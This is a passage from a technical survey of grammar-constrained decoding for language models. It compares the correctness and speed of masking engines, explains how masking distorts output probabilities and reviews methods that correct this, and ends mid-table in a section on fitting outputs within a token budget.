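It is unclear how much accuracy this gains. Models handle oddly divided input text fairly well, and the evidence of harm is less direct than DOMINO's measurements of forced boundaries, so it makes sense to fix the boundaries first.

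### Free text

A free-text field allows nearly every token, so each of its states can have over 100,000 outgoing transitions, which slows compilation and uses a lot of memory. Koo and colleagues replace these transitions with one that represents a class of tokens, such as all tokens without a line break, and store the mask for that class in advance. A rule for a summary with three to five bullet points then needs only a few such transitions.

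If a token fits both an ordinary transition and a class, the program follows the ordinary one. This rule of thumb works because free text usually ends at a clear delimiter, such as a line break. But a class transition covers only whole tokens, so a token that combines a full stop with a line break fits neither the free text nor the delimiter after it. The shortcut then forces a token boundary there again.

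### Split characters and faulty libraries

Some tokens contain only part of a character. Computers store text as bytes, and in UTF-8, the usual encoding, most characters outside the basic Latin alphabet take two to four bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) shows a Devanagari letter stored as the bytes E0 A4 85, which a tokenizer splits after the second byte. Neither token can be decoded into a character alone, so a program that converts tokens to text one at a time gets a different result from one that converts the whole sequence. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8*, a version of the same work, proves that byte-level tokenizers cannot avoid this problem unless they can fail on some characters, and traces real bugs to it.

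A rule with this fault may work on English text but fail on Hindi or emoji. The fix is to have the automaton read bytes instead of characters, as Xu and Bouyarmane do for their prefix trees.

Other faults come from the libraries themselves. *Pitfalls, Subtleties, and Techniques in Automata-Based Subword-Level Constrained Generation*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports many subtle problems in building such a system for Llama 2. Some were present in existing libraries, and they can lower a model's performance. The paper recommends a pipeline that goes from characters to canonical tokens. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, found that some tools blocked tokens they should have allowed, or never finished preparing a simple grammar.

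Li and colleagues tested for wrongly blocked tokens by feeding 1,000 correct, existing programs per language through each engine, one token at a time. An engine failed on a program if its mask blocked the program's next token at any point. Most engines passed more than 99% of the programs, but Formatron passed only 67% of SQL queries because it rejected the short names that queries give to columns. LLGuidance, the engine behind the Guidance library, reported that the grammar for the language Go was too complex and stopped.

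In *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, Robin Picard compared entire masks from three engines. He works for .txt, which makes one of them, dotjson. Wherever the engines disagreed about a token, he had each engine that allowed it finish the output, then checked the result against the schema. A valid output proved that the engines that blocked the token were wrong, and an invalid one counted against the engine that had allowed it. The test covered 431,966 positions in outputs for 5,047 schemas.

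| Engine | Tokens wrongly blocked | Tokens wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| LLGuidance | 1,470,773 | 429 |
| XGrammar | 90,877 | 3,417,108 |
| dotjson | 0 | 0 |

With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each engine made some 65 billion decisions, so even 3.4 million errors are only about 0.005% of the total. One mistake about a free-text field can also add thousands of errors at a single position. The zeros for dotjson need some caution because the company excluded millions of disagreements for each engine, including 3.4 million for its own, as deliberate departures from the standard. The method also can't detect errors that all three engines share.

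On a test of tool calling, Qwen3-14B scored 78.2% without a constraint, 75.3% with LLGuidance, 75.8% with XGrammar and 80.2% with dotjson. Picard attributes the lower scores to wrongly blocked tokens. But LLGuidance had 16 times as many of these as XGrammar and scored only 0.5 points lower, so their number is a poor guide to how much the score falls. Blocking a single token can matter a great deal if the model would have chosen it, but the model might never have chosen thousands of the others.

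A validator tends to reject output that contains a wrongly allowed token, but it won't detect a wrongly blocked one, because the output is still valid even if it is worse. Developers can find many wrongly blocked tokens with the test that Li and colleagues used, which runs known good outputs through the mask and checks whether it blocks any of their tokens.

### Setup time and cost per token

An engine can work out which tokens the rule allows before generation, during it, or partly in each. With a pushdown automaton, some checks have to wait until generation because the stack can take too many forms. *XGrammar* (2024) points out that these checks take a lot of computation when a vocabulary has up to 128,000 tokens and one token can open or close several levels of nesting. For each state, XGrammar therefore sorts the tokens in advance into those always allowed, those always blocked, and those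 that depend on the rest of the stack. It checks only the last group during generation.

In 2024, DOMINO needed one to five seconds of preparation for most grammars and about 20 for C. It then generated JSON for the GSM8K problems up to 1.77 times as fast as the unconstrained model, because it predicted several easy tokens at once and checked them in one pass of the model. It ran at about 80% of the unconstrained speed on C code, which is harder to predict.

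Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, compared several engines on real schemas, using Llama 3.1 8B on one A100 graphics processor. These are median times across five sets of schemas:

| Engine | Setup (seconds) | Time per token, including the model (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | 15–17 |
| Guidance | up to 0.01 | 6–9 |
| llama.cpp | 0.05–0.06 | 27–30 |
| Outlines | 3.5–8 | 30–47 |

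Guidance was faster than the model alone because it doesn't run the model for each token when inserting text that the schema fully determines. This shortcut can also force unnatural tokens on the model. XGrammar had to run on different serving software, where it needed 0.1 to 0.3 seconds of setup and was slower per token than Guidance.

The most recent figures come from Li and colleagues, who in August 2026 measured only the time needed to compute the mask. These are averages per token in milliseconds, with the vocabulary of Llama 3:

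| Engine | JSON schemas | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 26 | 310 | 325 |
| GreatGramma (Park and colleagues) | 8.6 | 21 | 21 |
| LLGuidance | 0.07 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| PSC (Li and colleagues) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

PSC handles the number of possible stacks, which may be infinite, by sorting them into finitely many classes and computing one mask for each class in advance. Li and colleagues prove that, for a large class of grammars that includes most programming languages, a finite-state automaton can recognize the stacks that permit a given token. They combine these automata, one for each token, into a single automaton that reads the current stack and identifies its class. The program can therefore find the right mask in a single pass over the stack.

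PSC's main drawback is its preparation time, which is about half a minute for a typical JSON schema, eight minutes for Java and 78 minutes for SQL. Preparing SQL also takes 255 gigabytes of memory. Compared with LLGuidance, PSC makes up for its preparation time after 20 to 40 seconds of generation for a JSON schema, and after 47 minutes for SQL with a small Llama model. A model's developer could also prepare the common programming languages once and share the results.

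An engine's speed figures are hard to interpret without knowing the rule it was tested on. Xu and Bouyarmane measured XGrammar at about 6 microseconds per token on a flat list of names, while Li and colleagues measured it at 26,000 microseconds on JSON schemas. The two studies used different rules, software versions and computers, and Li and colleagues converted their grammars from one common format, which may not suit XGrammar. The studies roughly agree on LLGuidance, which took 73 to 141 microseconds per token on lists and 72 on schemas.

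Adding 0.07 milliseconds to a model's 15 milliseconds per token slows it by less than half a percent, so the choice between LLGuidance and PSC hardly matters for a single user with a JSON schema. It matters more with small models, complex grammars and servers that handle many requests at once, because the model's time per token shrinks while each request still needs its own mask.

### How much of real schemas the engines support

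No engine supports every feature of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from public code, web services and configuration files, and defined three kinds of coverage. Declared coverage is the share of schemas an engine accepts without reporting an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the test output also satisfied the schema. True coverage is the share for which the engine's constraint is both sound and complete. Testing can't measure it, because a schema usually permits infinitely many outputs. Empirical coverage divided by declared coverage gives the compliance rate, which indicates how far a user can trust an engine that has accepted a schema.

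They tested eight of the ten sets of schemas, leaving out the easiest and the hardest. Llama 3.2 1B produced one output per schema, with at most 40 seconds for compilation and 40 for generation. Guidance had the highest empirical coverage on six sets and llama.cpp on the other two, and the best engine supported twice as many schemas as the worst. Outlines failed on many schemas because it ran out of time. For example, it could take between 40 seconds and ten minutes to process limits on the length of a list. The commercial services from OpenAI and Google had the lowest coverage on all but one set, but very high compliance rates. They reject schemas they can't enforce, which is inconvenient but shows the developer which schemas the guarantee doesn't cover.

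Geng and colleagues released the benchmark through the Guidance project, so the winning engine is again linked to the people who ran the test. Checking that a single output is valid also doesn't show whether the engine wrongly blocked other tokens, so an engine can score well on empirical coverage and still make the model's answers worse.

Picard's later test suggests that the engines now accept most schemas, though he used only schemas that came with a known valid example. Of these 5,047 schemas, dotjson failed to compile 8.0%, LLGuidance 8.4% and XGrammar 0.8%. XGrammar's low figure is partly misleading because XGrammar tends to accept features it doesn't support without enforcing them. This also helps explain why it wrongly allowed 3.4 million tokens.

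When an engine doesn't support a schema fully, developers can check the finished output instead. *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, tested this on the same 9,558 schemas. Some popular engines covered only about 50% of them. A simple loop that validates the output and returns any errors to the model for another attempt covered 95%, and typically took one to three seconds longer per schema. The loop can't guarantee a valid result, but it works with any feature the validator supports. The two methods also work well together, with the mask enforcing the parts of the schema that the engine supports and the validator checking the rest.

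## How masking distorts the model's probabilities, and how to correct it

A mask that allows exactly the right tokens can still change how often each valid output appears, because decoding rescales the allowed tokens' probabilities at each step. A short calculation gives the size of the change.

### The product formula

A language model's probability for a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Write p(x) for this product, where x is a valid output of n tokens, counting the end token. Masking divides each token's probability by the allowed mass at that step, so it produces x with probability

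q(x) = p(x) / (Z_1 Z_2 ... Z_n).

Every allowed mass is at most 1, so q(x) is at least p(x). Masking therefore never makes a valid output less likely. It moves all the probability of invalid outputs to valid ones.

It doesn't go to them in proportion, though. The conditioned distribution divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, V, which is the total probability of all valid outputs. If the model rates one valid output as twice as likely as another, so does the conditioned distribution. Masking divides by a product that can differ from one output to the next. For two valid outputs x and y,

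q(x) / q(y) = p(x) / p(y) × (product for y) / (product for x).

The outputs with the smallest products gain the most. They pass through points where the model put most of its probability on blocked tokens.

Masking changes the relative probabilities of two valid outputs only if their products of allowed masses differ. Suppose every valid output has to begin with a brace, and the model gives the brace a probability of 0.001. That factor appears in every product, so it cancels out of the ratio. A low allowed mass causes distortion only if it appears in the products for some valid outputs but not others.

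### Seventeen strings

The standard example comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), and *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version. A model writes strings of five bits, choosing 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each time, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The constraint is that a string starting with 0 may continue only with 0. That leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1.

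For 00000, the allowed mass is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four. The product is 1/16, so masking produces 00000 with probability (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2. For a string that starts with 1, the mask never blocks anything, so the product is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. The valid strings have a total probability of 17/32, so the conditioned distribution gives each of them (1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17.

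| String | Model alone | Masking | Conditioned distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 that start with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 15 invalid strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Masking produces 00000 8.5 times too often, and each of the other valid strings only about half as often as it should.

Park and colleagues tried a version of this on a real model, Mixtral 8x7B, by asking it for a binary string ending in 1. It did so about 90% of the time without a constraint, but only 30% of the time with a mask for the same 17 strings. About half of the masked outputs began with 0, after which the mask allowed no string ending in 1.

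### Traps in real outputs

The same thing happens when a programmer's tool restricts a model to functions that exist. In an example from *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025), a model has to name the function that computes a matrix's rank in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. It gives a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19.21% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which exists but does something else.

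Under the mask, `matrix_power` rises to 57.70% and the correct name only to 20.12%. The mask allows the token "matrix" because some valid names begin with it, and the model picks it about 60% of the time. Two tokens later, the mask blocks "rank", which holds 99.59% of the probability, and leaves only a few names to which the model had given very low probability. The conditioned distribution would give the correct name at least 45% and `matrix_power` at most about 1%.

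Greedy decoding falls into the same trap even though rescaling doesn't affect its choices, since it also starts with "matrix".

Masking can also leave a model with no good way to continue free text. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, describe a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it can't then finish the word "mortgage". Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, asked Mistral 7B for a short history without the letter A. With a mask, the model wrote "investiging computionl modeles" and began to use Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones.

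The usual measure of this distortion is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities two distributions give to an output. It is 0 if the distributions are identical. In the 17-string example, the divergence from the conditioned distribution to the masked one is 0.47. Studies measure it in different directions and estimate it in different ways, so their figures aren't comparable.

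### What an exact correction needs

The conditioned distribution can also be written one token at a time. Each token's weight is its probability under the model multiplied by its expected future grammaticality, Park and colleagues' term for the probability that the model would produce a valid output if it continued without a mask after that token. For the first bit in the example, the expected future grammaticality is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The weights are 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17, matching the conditioned distribution.

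Masking in effect sets this number to 1 for every allowed token, however unlikely a valid ending is. Computing the number exactly is infeasible for a real model. Each token's probability depends on everything before it, so a program would have to run the model on every possible continuation. The methods below either estimate the number or work without it.

### Discarding invalid outputs

Rejection sampling, which checks each output and retries if it is invalid, follows the conditioned distribution exactly. It takes 1/V attempts on average, which is about 1.9 for the 17 strings but can be far higher. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for the database program SQLite, in a format that a grammar specified. Only 2 of 500 outputs were valid, or about one in every 250 attempts.

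Park and colleagues' method, Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures (ASAp), learns from earlier attempts. It works as follows:

1. Generate an output with the mask, and record how much probability the mask blocked after each prefix.
2. Use these records to lower the estimated chance of a valid ending for each prefix along the way. Every estimate starts at 1, which is the same as plain masking.
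3. Generate the next output with the new estimates as weights, and repeat.

In the 17-string example, a single visit to 00000 lowers the estimate for a first 0 from 1 to 1/16, and every later sample follows the right distribution. Real grammars have far more prefixes to visit. ASAp's outputs are always valid and their distribution eventually converges to the conditioned one, but Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues point out that it can first move further away and may need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. On the SQLite task, 100 ASAp samples were further from the conditioned distribution than samples from plain masking.

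Melcer and colleagues describe ASAp differently, as rejection sampling that never draws the same invalid output twice. Even the first accepted output is then an exact sample from the model's distribution over valid outputs, though getting one may take many attempts. In their toy test, with three letters and strings of length three, the divergence from that distribution was close to 0 for every rule. But when only two of the 27 strings were valid, the method ran the model 5.7 times for each token of output, compared with 1.8 times for masking. For long outputs with many ways to go wrong, it is about as slow as ordinary rejection sampling.

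### Revising a finished output

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with one valid output and revises it repeatedly. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues apply a standard version, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm:

1. Generate an output x with the mask.
2. Choose a position in x, keep everything before it, and generate the rest again with the mask. Call the result y.
3. Replace x with y with probability min(1, [p(y) s(x|y)] / [p(x) s(y|x)]), where s(y|x) is the chance of proposing y when the current output is x. Otherwise keep x.
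4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times and return the last output.

The unknown total V would appear both above and below the line in step 3, so it cancels out. The simplest variant, Restart, always discards the whole output and starts again. The chance of proposing y is then q(y), and by the product formula the expression in step 3 reduces to

min(1, (product for y) / (product for x)).

The program already has both products, because it computed every allowed mass while generating.

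In the 17-string example, a move from 00000 to a string that starts with 1 always succeeds, while a move in the other direction succeeds one time in 16. The probability of 00000 starts at 50% and falls to 27% after one revision, 10% after three and 7% after five. It approaches 1/17, or 5.9%.

Every intermediate output is valid, and the distribution gets steadily closer to the conditioned one, provided that the program always has some chance of restarting from the beginning. Each revision takes up to one extra generation. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested 36 problems in program synthesis and parsing with Llama 3.1 8B. After ten revisions, the divergence was lower than with masking by a factor of about five for Restart, 2.1 for a variant that cuts at a random position, and 2.4 for Priority, which tends to cut where the model is uncertain. These ratios are rough because the researchers could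 measure the divergence only up to an unknown constant.

They also tested whether better samples are more useful for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many varied inputs. They gave a fuzzer 100 starting files from each method, ran it for an hour, and measured the share of the program's branches it reached.

| Source of the starting files | SQLite (%) | XML parser (%) |
|---|---|---|
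| Masking | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| ASAp | 29.9 | 11.1 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo (Priority, ten revisions) | 33.7 | 12.8 |

Two revisions gave about the same coverage as masking, and five fell in between. On SQLite, however, the variants that came closest to the conditioned distribution had slightly lower coverage than the others. Matching the model's probabilities more closely therefore explains only part of the gain. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that Priority does well because it explores variations of the same file.

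### Weighting several outputs

A program can also generate several outputs at once and correct their proportions afterwards, which is called importance sampling. Masking divides each output's probability by the product of its allowed masses, so the program weights each output by that product and then picks one in proportion to the weights. Suppose ten masked samples from the 17-string example contain five copies of 00000, each with weight 1/16, and five other strings, each with weight 1. The program then picks 00000 with probability (5/16) / (5/16 + 5) = 1/17.

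The weakness of this method is that it spends as much computation on hopeless outputs as on promising ones. Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the proportions during generation. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, introduced it for language models, at a cost similar to that of beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial outputs at each step. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use three steps, which they repeat until every output is complete:

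1. Extend each partial output by one token, with the mask.
2. Multiply its weight by the allowed mass at that step.
3. If the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of partial outputs in proportion to the weights. This copies promising ones and drops others. Then make all the weights equal.

If the program redraws after every token, the share of strings in a large set that start with 0 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17.

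With enough partial outputs, the results converge to the conditioned distribution. For importance sampling, the number needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between the masked and conditioned distributions. Both methods therefore benefit from better proposals than the plain mask, such as the lookahead proposals in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026).

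Loula and colleagues measured the effect of the weights separately, using ten outputs at a time from Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy in writing SQL queries rose from 55.9% with masking to 59.7% with weights. The average drug-likeness score of generated molecules rose from 0.19 to 0.23. Accuracy stayed at about 8% on a third task, writing the goal of a block-stacking puzzle in a planning language. They conclude that the gains are modest and that masking may do less harm in such tasks than in ordinary prose.

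The full method did far better on two of these tasks, reaching 41.9% on puzzle goals and 0.58 on molecules, but it also used extra checks. For the puzzles, it simulated a known correct plan and tested whether the resulting state fitted the stated goal. Much of the improvement comes from the additional information provided by these checks, which rarely added more than 30 milliseconds per token.

### Estimating the allowed mass

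These weights require the allowed mass at each step. An automaton provides it cheaply, but some rules need a slow check, such as running part of a program, and repeating the check for over 100,000 tokens would take too long. Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive weighted rejection sampling checks only a few tokens:

1. Draw a token from the model's distribution and check it. If the rule forbids it, remove it from the list and draw again, until an allowed token comes up. This is the next token of the output.
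2. Continue drawing in the same way until a second allowed token comes up, which may be the same one.
3. Estimate the allowed mass as (1 − r) / (n + 1), where r is the total probability of the tokens removed in step 1 and n is the number removed in both steps.

Sequential Monte Carlo only needs its estimates of the allowed mass to be correct on average. Suppose one allowed token has probability 0.6 and one forbidden token has probability 0.4. The estimate is 1 if the forbidden token never comes up (probability 0.36), 0.5 if it comes up in step 2 (0.24), and 0.3 if it comes up in step 1 (0.40). None of these equals the true allowed mass of 0.6, but their average, weighted by probability, is 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.6.

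Step 1 alone reproduces the masked distribution exactly, so it saves time without reducing the distortion. Using the estimates as weights corrects the distortion. The number of checks depends mostly on how many forbidden tokens have a probability comparable to that of all the allowed tokens combined, and there are usually few such tokens. The method is therefore faster with models that already tend to follow the rule. Lipkin and colleagues report better speed and accuracy than existing methods across five tasks, including SQL, JSON and molecules.

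### Backtracking

AdapTrack lets the model go back and replace earlier tokens, much as programmers delete `matrix_rank` and type something else when they discover it no longer exists. After each new token, the program uses the amount of probability the checker has blocked to recalculate how likely each earlier token should have been. It keeps an earlier token with probability equal to the new value divided by the old one, and otherwise returns to that point and picks a different token. In the PyTorch example, the probability of "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the program keeps it less than 1% of the time.

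In the 17-string example, a first 0 must pass four such tests, with probabilities 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17. The chance of ending with 00000 is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17, so a single run gives exactly the right probability. In general, Li and colleagues prove that the outputs are always valid and that the ratios are correct among the outputs explored during decoding. The method treats branches it hasn't visited as entirely valid.

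One test uses 419 functions from the first version of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, which the second version keeps under longer names. The prompt doesn't specify the version, but the checker can identify which names exist. Other tests use completions of real code from GitHub, and two standard sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with a TypeScript type checker. The table gives the percentage correct with greedy decoding.

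| Model and task | No constraint | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, longer TensorFlow names | 6.0 | 11.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, longer TensorFlow names | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, code from GitHub | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, HumanEval | 65.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| StarCoder2 7B, HumanEval | 37.7 | 37.1 | 37.7 |
| StarCoder2 7B, MBPP | 56.7 | 52.1 | 54.4 |

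The large gains are on tasks designed so that the model's first choice is a name that doesn't exist. On ordinary programming problems, the gains are a few points. In the last row, AdapTrack does worse than unconstrained generation, which Li and colleagues attribute to limitations of the checker. Backtracking can't recover a good program that the checker rejects.

AdapTrack ran the model about 20% more often than masking when the short names were valid, and 60% more often when the longer names were valid. It kept most of its benefit when it could go back at most two to eight tokens, depending on the task.

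Melcer and colleagues' method also backtracks, but only after the model has generated a forbidden token. It usually keeps most of the text written so far, which makes it a compromise between masking and exact sampling. In their toy test, one rule forbade every string that starts with A except AAC. Masking had a divergence of 0.38 and ran the model 1.11 times per token, while their method had a divergence of 0.15 and ran it 1.21 times per token.

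### Learning the correction in advance

All these methods need extra work for each request. Özgü and colleagues do the work once for each combination of model and grammar. Their system, SHIM, estimates the chance of a valid ending from information that many constrained-decoding engines already keep. This includes the parser's state, which records the position in the grammar, and the lexer's state, which records how much of the current word or symbol the model has written. After "(bv", for example, the lexer's state has narrowed the next operator to bvand, bvlshr and bvor, but the parser's state won't change until the word is complete.

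1. Generate 1,000 outputs from the model without a mask.
2. Run each one through the parser, recording the two states and the next token at every step, and label every step by whether the finished output was valid.
3. Train a small statistical model to predict the label. This takes at most five minutes.
4. During generation, multiply the probability of each allowed token by the prediction, then rescale.

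They tested it with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for formulas about strings of bits. These are averages over all 14, using the simpler of their two full versions:

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| ASAp | 0.35 | 16.6 |
| SHIM | 0.04 | 2.5 |

SHIM was even faster than masking, probably because it avoided some of the long outputs that follow a bad early choice. The comparison puts ASAp at a disadvantage because Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples, given how much computation it needed. Its slowness is still a real drawback, since it took about 84 minutes to produce one sample with a full SQL grammar. In a small trial that measured only time, Markov chain Monte Carlo took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output.

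SHIM's outputs are always valid, but they aren't guaranteed to follow the conditioned distribution, and generating more of them doesn't bring them closer to it. SHIM gives the same correction to any two prefixes with the same states and next token, even if the model would continue them differently. It did better than masking on three of four SQL queries and worse on the fourth, which joined two tables. It also needs valid examples to learn from. On a task like the SQLite test files, where 0.4% of outputs were valid, 1,000 outputs would contain about four valid ones.

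*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the language model itself, through reinforcement learning under the mask. For each training input, the model generates three random outputs and one from beam search, all with the mask. A frozen copy of the original model then scores them without the mask. The score depends partly on the output's probability given the input. This is p(x), not q(x), so an output doesn't score higher because masking inflated its probability. The score also depends on how well the copy can reconstruct the input from the output, which penalizes vague answers. Training makes outputs that score above the rest of their group more likely, and it requires only inputs, without correct answers.

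After training, the model uses greedy decoding with the mask, which takes the same amount of computation as before. Across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, scores rose by an average of 9.8 points out of 100. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, improved from 34 to 57 at translating English into written labels for signs in a sign language and from 44 to 58 at finding names of people and places, but only from 38 to 39 at classifying scientific abstracts.

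Tuccio and colleagues also compared this model with importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo, both of which generated ten times as much text. The trained model did clearly better on sign language and tied on names, but importance sampling did better on abstracts, scoring 44 to the trained model's 40. For the larger models, beam search without training was better at finding names, scoring 86 against 79 on the largest model.

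These results don't show how much of the gain comes from removing distortion, because GrammarRL trains the model to favour high-scoring outputs rather than to match the original model's conditioned distribution. The reconstruction part of the score also rewards something that has no effect on that distribution. Each new grammar requires new training.

### When correction is worth its cost

The product formula implies a limit on the distortion. Masking and the conditioned distribution both give every valid output at least its original probability p(x). These original probabilities add up to V, so the two can differ only in how they distribute the remaining 1 − V. If a model follows the rule 95% of the time without a mask, masking can change the probability of any particular kind of valid output by at most five percentage points compared with the conditioned distribution. Rejection sampling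 would then need only about 1.05 attempts per output. Modern models that follow common JSON schemas almost perfectly therefore have little need for the other methods.

Distortion may be large when V is low, but the compulsory brace example shows that it doesn't have to be. A developer can look for signs of distortion in a batch of masked outputs by comparing the products of their allowed masses, which the engine computes anyway. If the products are about equal, the batch shows no sign of distortion. If they vary widely, the developer can calculate the effective sample size, which is the square of the products' sum divided by the sum of their squares. For the ten bit strings above, it is 5.6, so they give about as much information as 5.6 outputs from the conditioned distribution. This check can miss a serious problem if the best valid outputs are so rare under masking that none appears in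 the batch.

The products vary most when the model assigns high probability to a prefix but the rule forbids its likely endings. This is a particular risk with lists of names that begin alike, such as functions in a library or tools available to an agent, if the list lacks the name that the model rates most probable. The results for AdapTrack suggest that correction is well worth 20% to 60% more model calls in such cases. Correction is harder to justify for SQL queries, where weighting ten outputs gained about four points, unless the application needs several outputs anyway.

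Weighting samples suits fuzzing and any system that generates many candidates and selects one by a vote or a test. These applications already generate the extra samples, so weighting them takes almost no additional computation. A service that must return one answer quickly is better off with short backtracking. If it uses the same grammar for millions of requests, it can also learn a correction in advance, because the computation is spread over all of them. Learning one makes little sense for a schema that a customer uses once.

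All these methods except GrammarRL aim to restore the model's original relative probabilities among valid outputs, so they help only to the extent that those probabilities favor good outputs. Some studies find that constraints reduce accuracy, but distortion may not explain these losses, since a mask can also interfere with the model's reasoning.

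## Making sure the output finishes and stays fluent

Ordinary masking allows a token if some valid output, however long, begins with the text so far plus that token. The mask doesn't account for the token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens the program will generate. A model writing JSON can therefore keep opening brackets, since enough closing brackets could still follow. If the budget runs out before they do, the output is invalid.

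Whitespace can have the same effect, since JSON permits any number of spaces and line breaks between its elements. The Outlines developer rlouf (2024), in *Provide more restrictive defaults for white space patterns in JSON*, describes repeated new lines as a common problem. According to the notes on the fix, a small model that should indent by 12 spaces often gives a high probability to a 13th, then a 14th, and never leaves the loop. Greedy decoding keeps adding spaces as long as a space is the most probable allowed token. Under random sampling, if each step has a 99% chance of adding another space, there is a 37% chance that the loop is still running after 100 tokens.

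The mask can make this worse by blocking the tokens the model would otherwise choose. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Malformed Function Calling JSON response*, quotes the company's documentation for JSON mode, an older feature. The documentation warned that unless the prompt also asks for JSON, the model may generate whitespace until it reaches the token limit. If the model puts most of its probability on ordinary prose, which the mask blocks, whitespace may be the most probable token still allowed.

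Limiting whitespace in the rule removes this particular loop, but lists, nested objects and free text can still run on.

### Counting the tokens left

Dang and colleagues propose globally constrained decoding, in which the mask allows a token only if a valid output can still fit in the remaining token budget. A forward pass finds the automaton states that each candidate token would lead to, and a backward pass finds the states from which the automaton can still reach acceptance in time.

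Take the end of the newspaper record, where the model is writing the quotation, and treat each word as one token. Three states are enough:

- State 0 is inside the quotation. A word keeps the automaton there, and a quotation mark moves it to state 1.
- State 1 follows the quotation. A closing brace moves the automaton to state 2.
- State 2 is the accepting state. The end token keeps the automaton there, so repeated end tokens can pad a short output to the full length.

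The backward pass starts from the end of the token budget. Each vector has one entry per state, set to 1 if the record can be completed from that state with the tokens left and 0 otherwise. With no tokens left, only state 2 qualifies, so the vector is (0, 0, 1). With one token left, state 1 also qualifies because a brace leads from it to state 2, so the vector is (0, 1, 1). With two tokens left, the vector is (1, 1, 1) because a quotation mark and a brace can complete the record from state 0.

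Now suppose the automaton is in state 0 with three tokens left. In the forward pass, a word leads to state 0, or (1, 0, 0), and a quotation mark leads to state 1, or (0, 1, 0). The program multiplies each of these vectors, entry by entry, by the backward vector for the tokens that would remain, and adds up the results. It allows the token if the sum is above zero. Two tokens would remain here, so the backward vector is (1, 1, 1) and both tokens pass. If the program draws a word, the next steps are:

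| Tokens left | State | Backward vector | Word | Quotation mark | Closing brace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| 2 | 0 | (0, 1, 1) | blocked | allowed | blocked |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | blocked | blocked | allowed |

An ordinary mask would allow a word at all three steps, and the record might never close.

Dang and colleagues store the automaton as matrices of zeros and ones, so a graphics processor can check the whole vocabulary at once. The method also works with nondeterministic automata, in which one token can lead from a state to several others. The forward vector then contains several ones. Nondeterministic automata save a lot of space when the rules are complicated. The token-level automaton for SQL has 31,858 states in nondeterministic form, while the attempt to build a deterministic version ran out of memory.

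The budget check adds very little time. Llama 3.1 8B took 1.69 milliseconds per token without a constraint, 1.83 with an ordinary mask and 1.86 with the new one. On a test of function calls with a budget of 128 tokens, the ordinary mask gave valid JSON about 95% of the time and the new mask 100%.

The guarantee holds only if at least one valid output fits within the budget. If none fits, the mask blocks every token at the first step, so the developer learns of the problem before the model generates any text.

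### Nested formats

When a rule needs a stack, the backward pass can't list every situation, because the stack can take infinitely many forms. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) instead calculates in advance the fewest tokens that can complete each kind of element in the grammar. During generation, the program adds up these minimums for everything still open and blocks any token that would leave too few tokens to finish. For example, if three brackets are open, four tokens remain and each bracket takes one token, the program blocks a fourth opening bracket because it would leave three tokens for four closing brackets.

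They tested this on 100 requests for JSON, with a limit only 10% above the length of the reference answer. These are the percentages for Gemma 2 2B:

| Method | Valid JSON | Follows the schema | Same content as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 1 | 0 |
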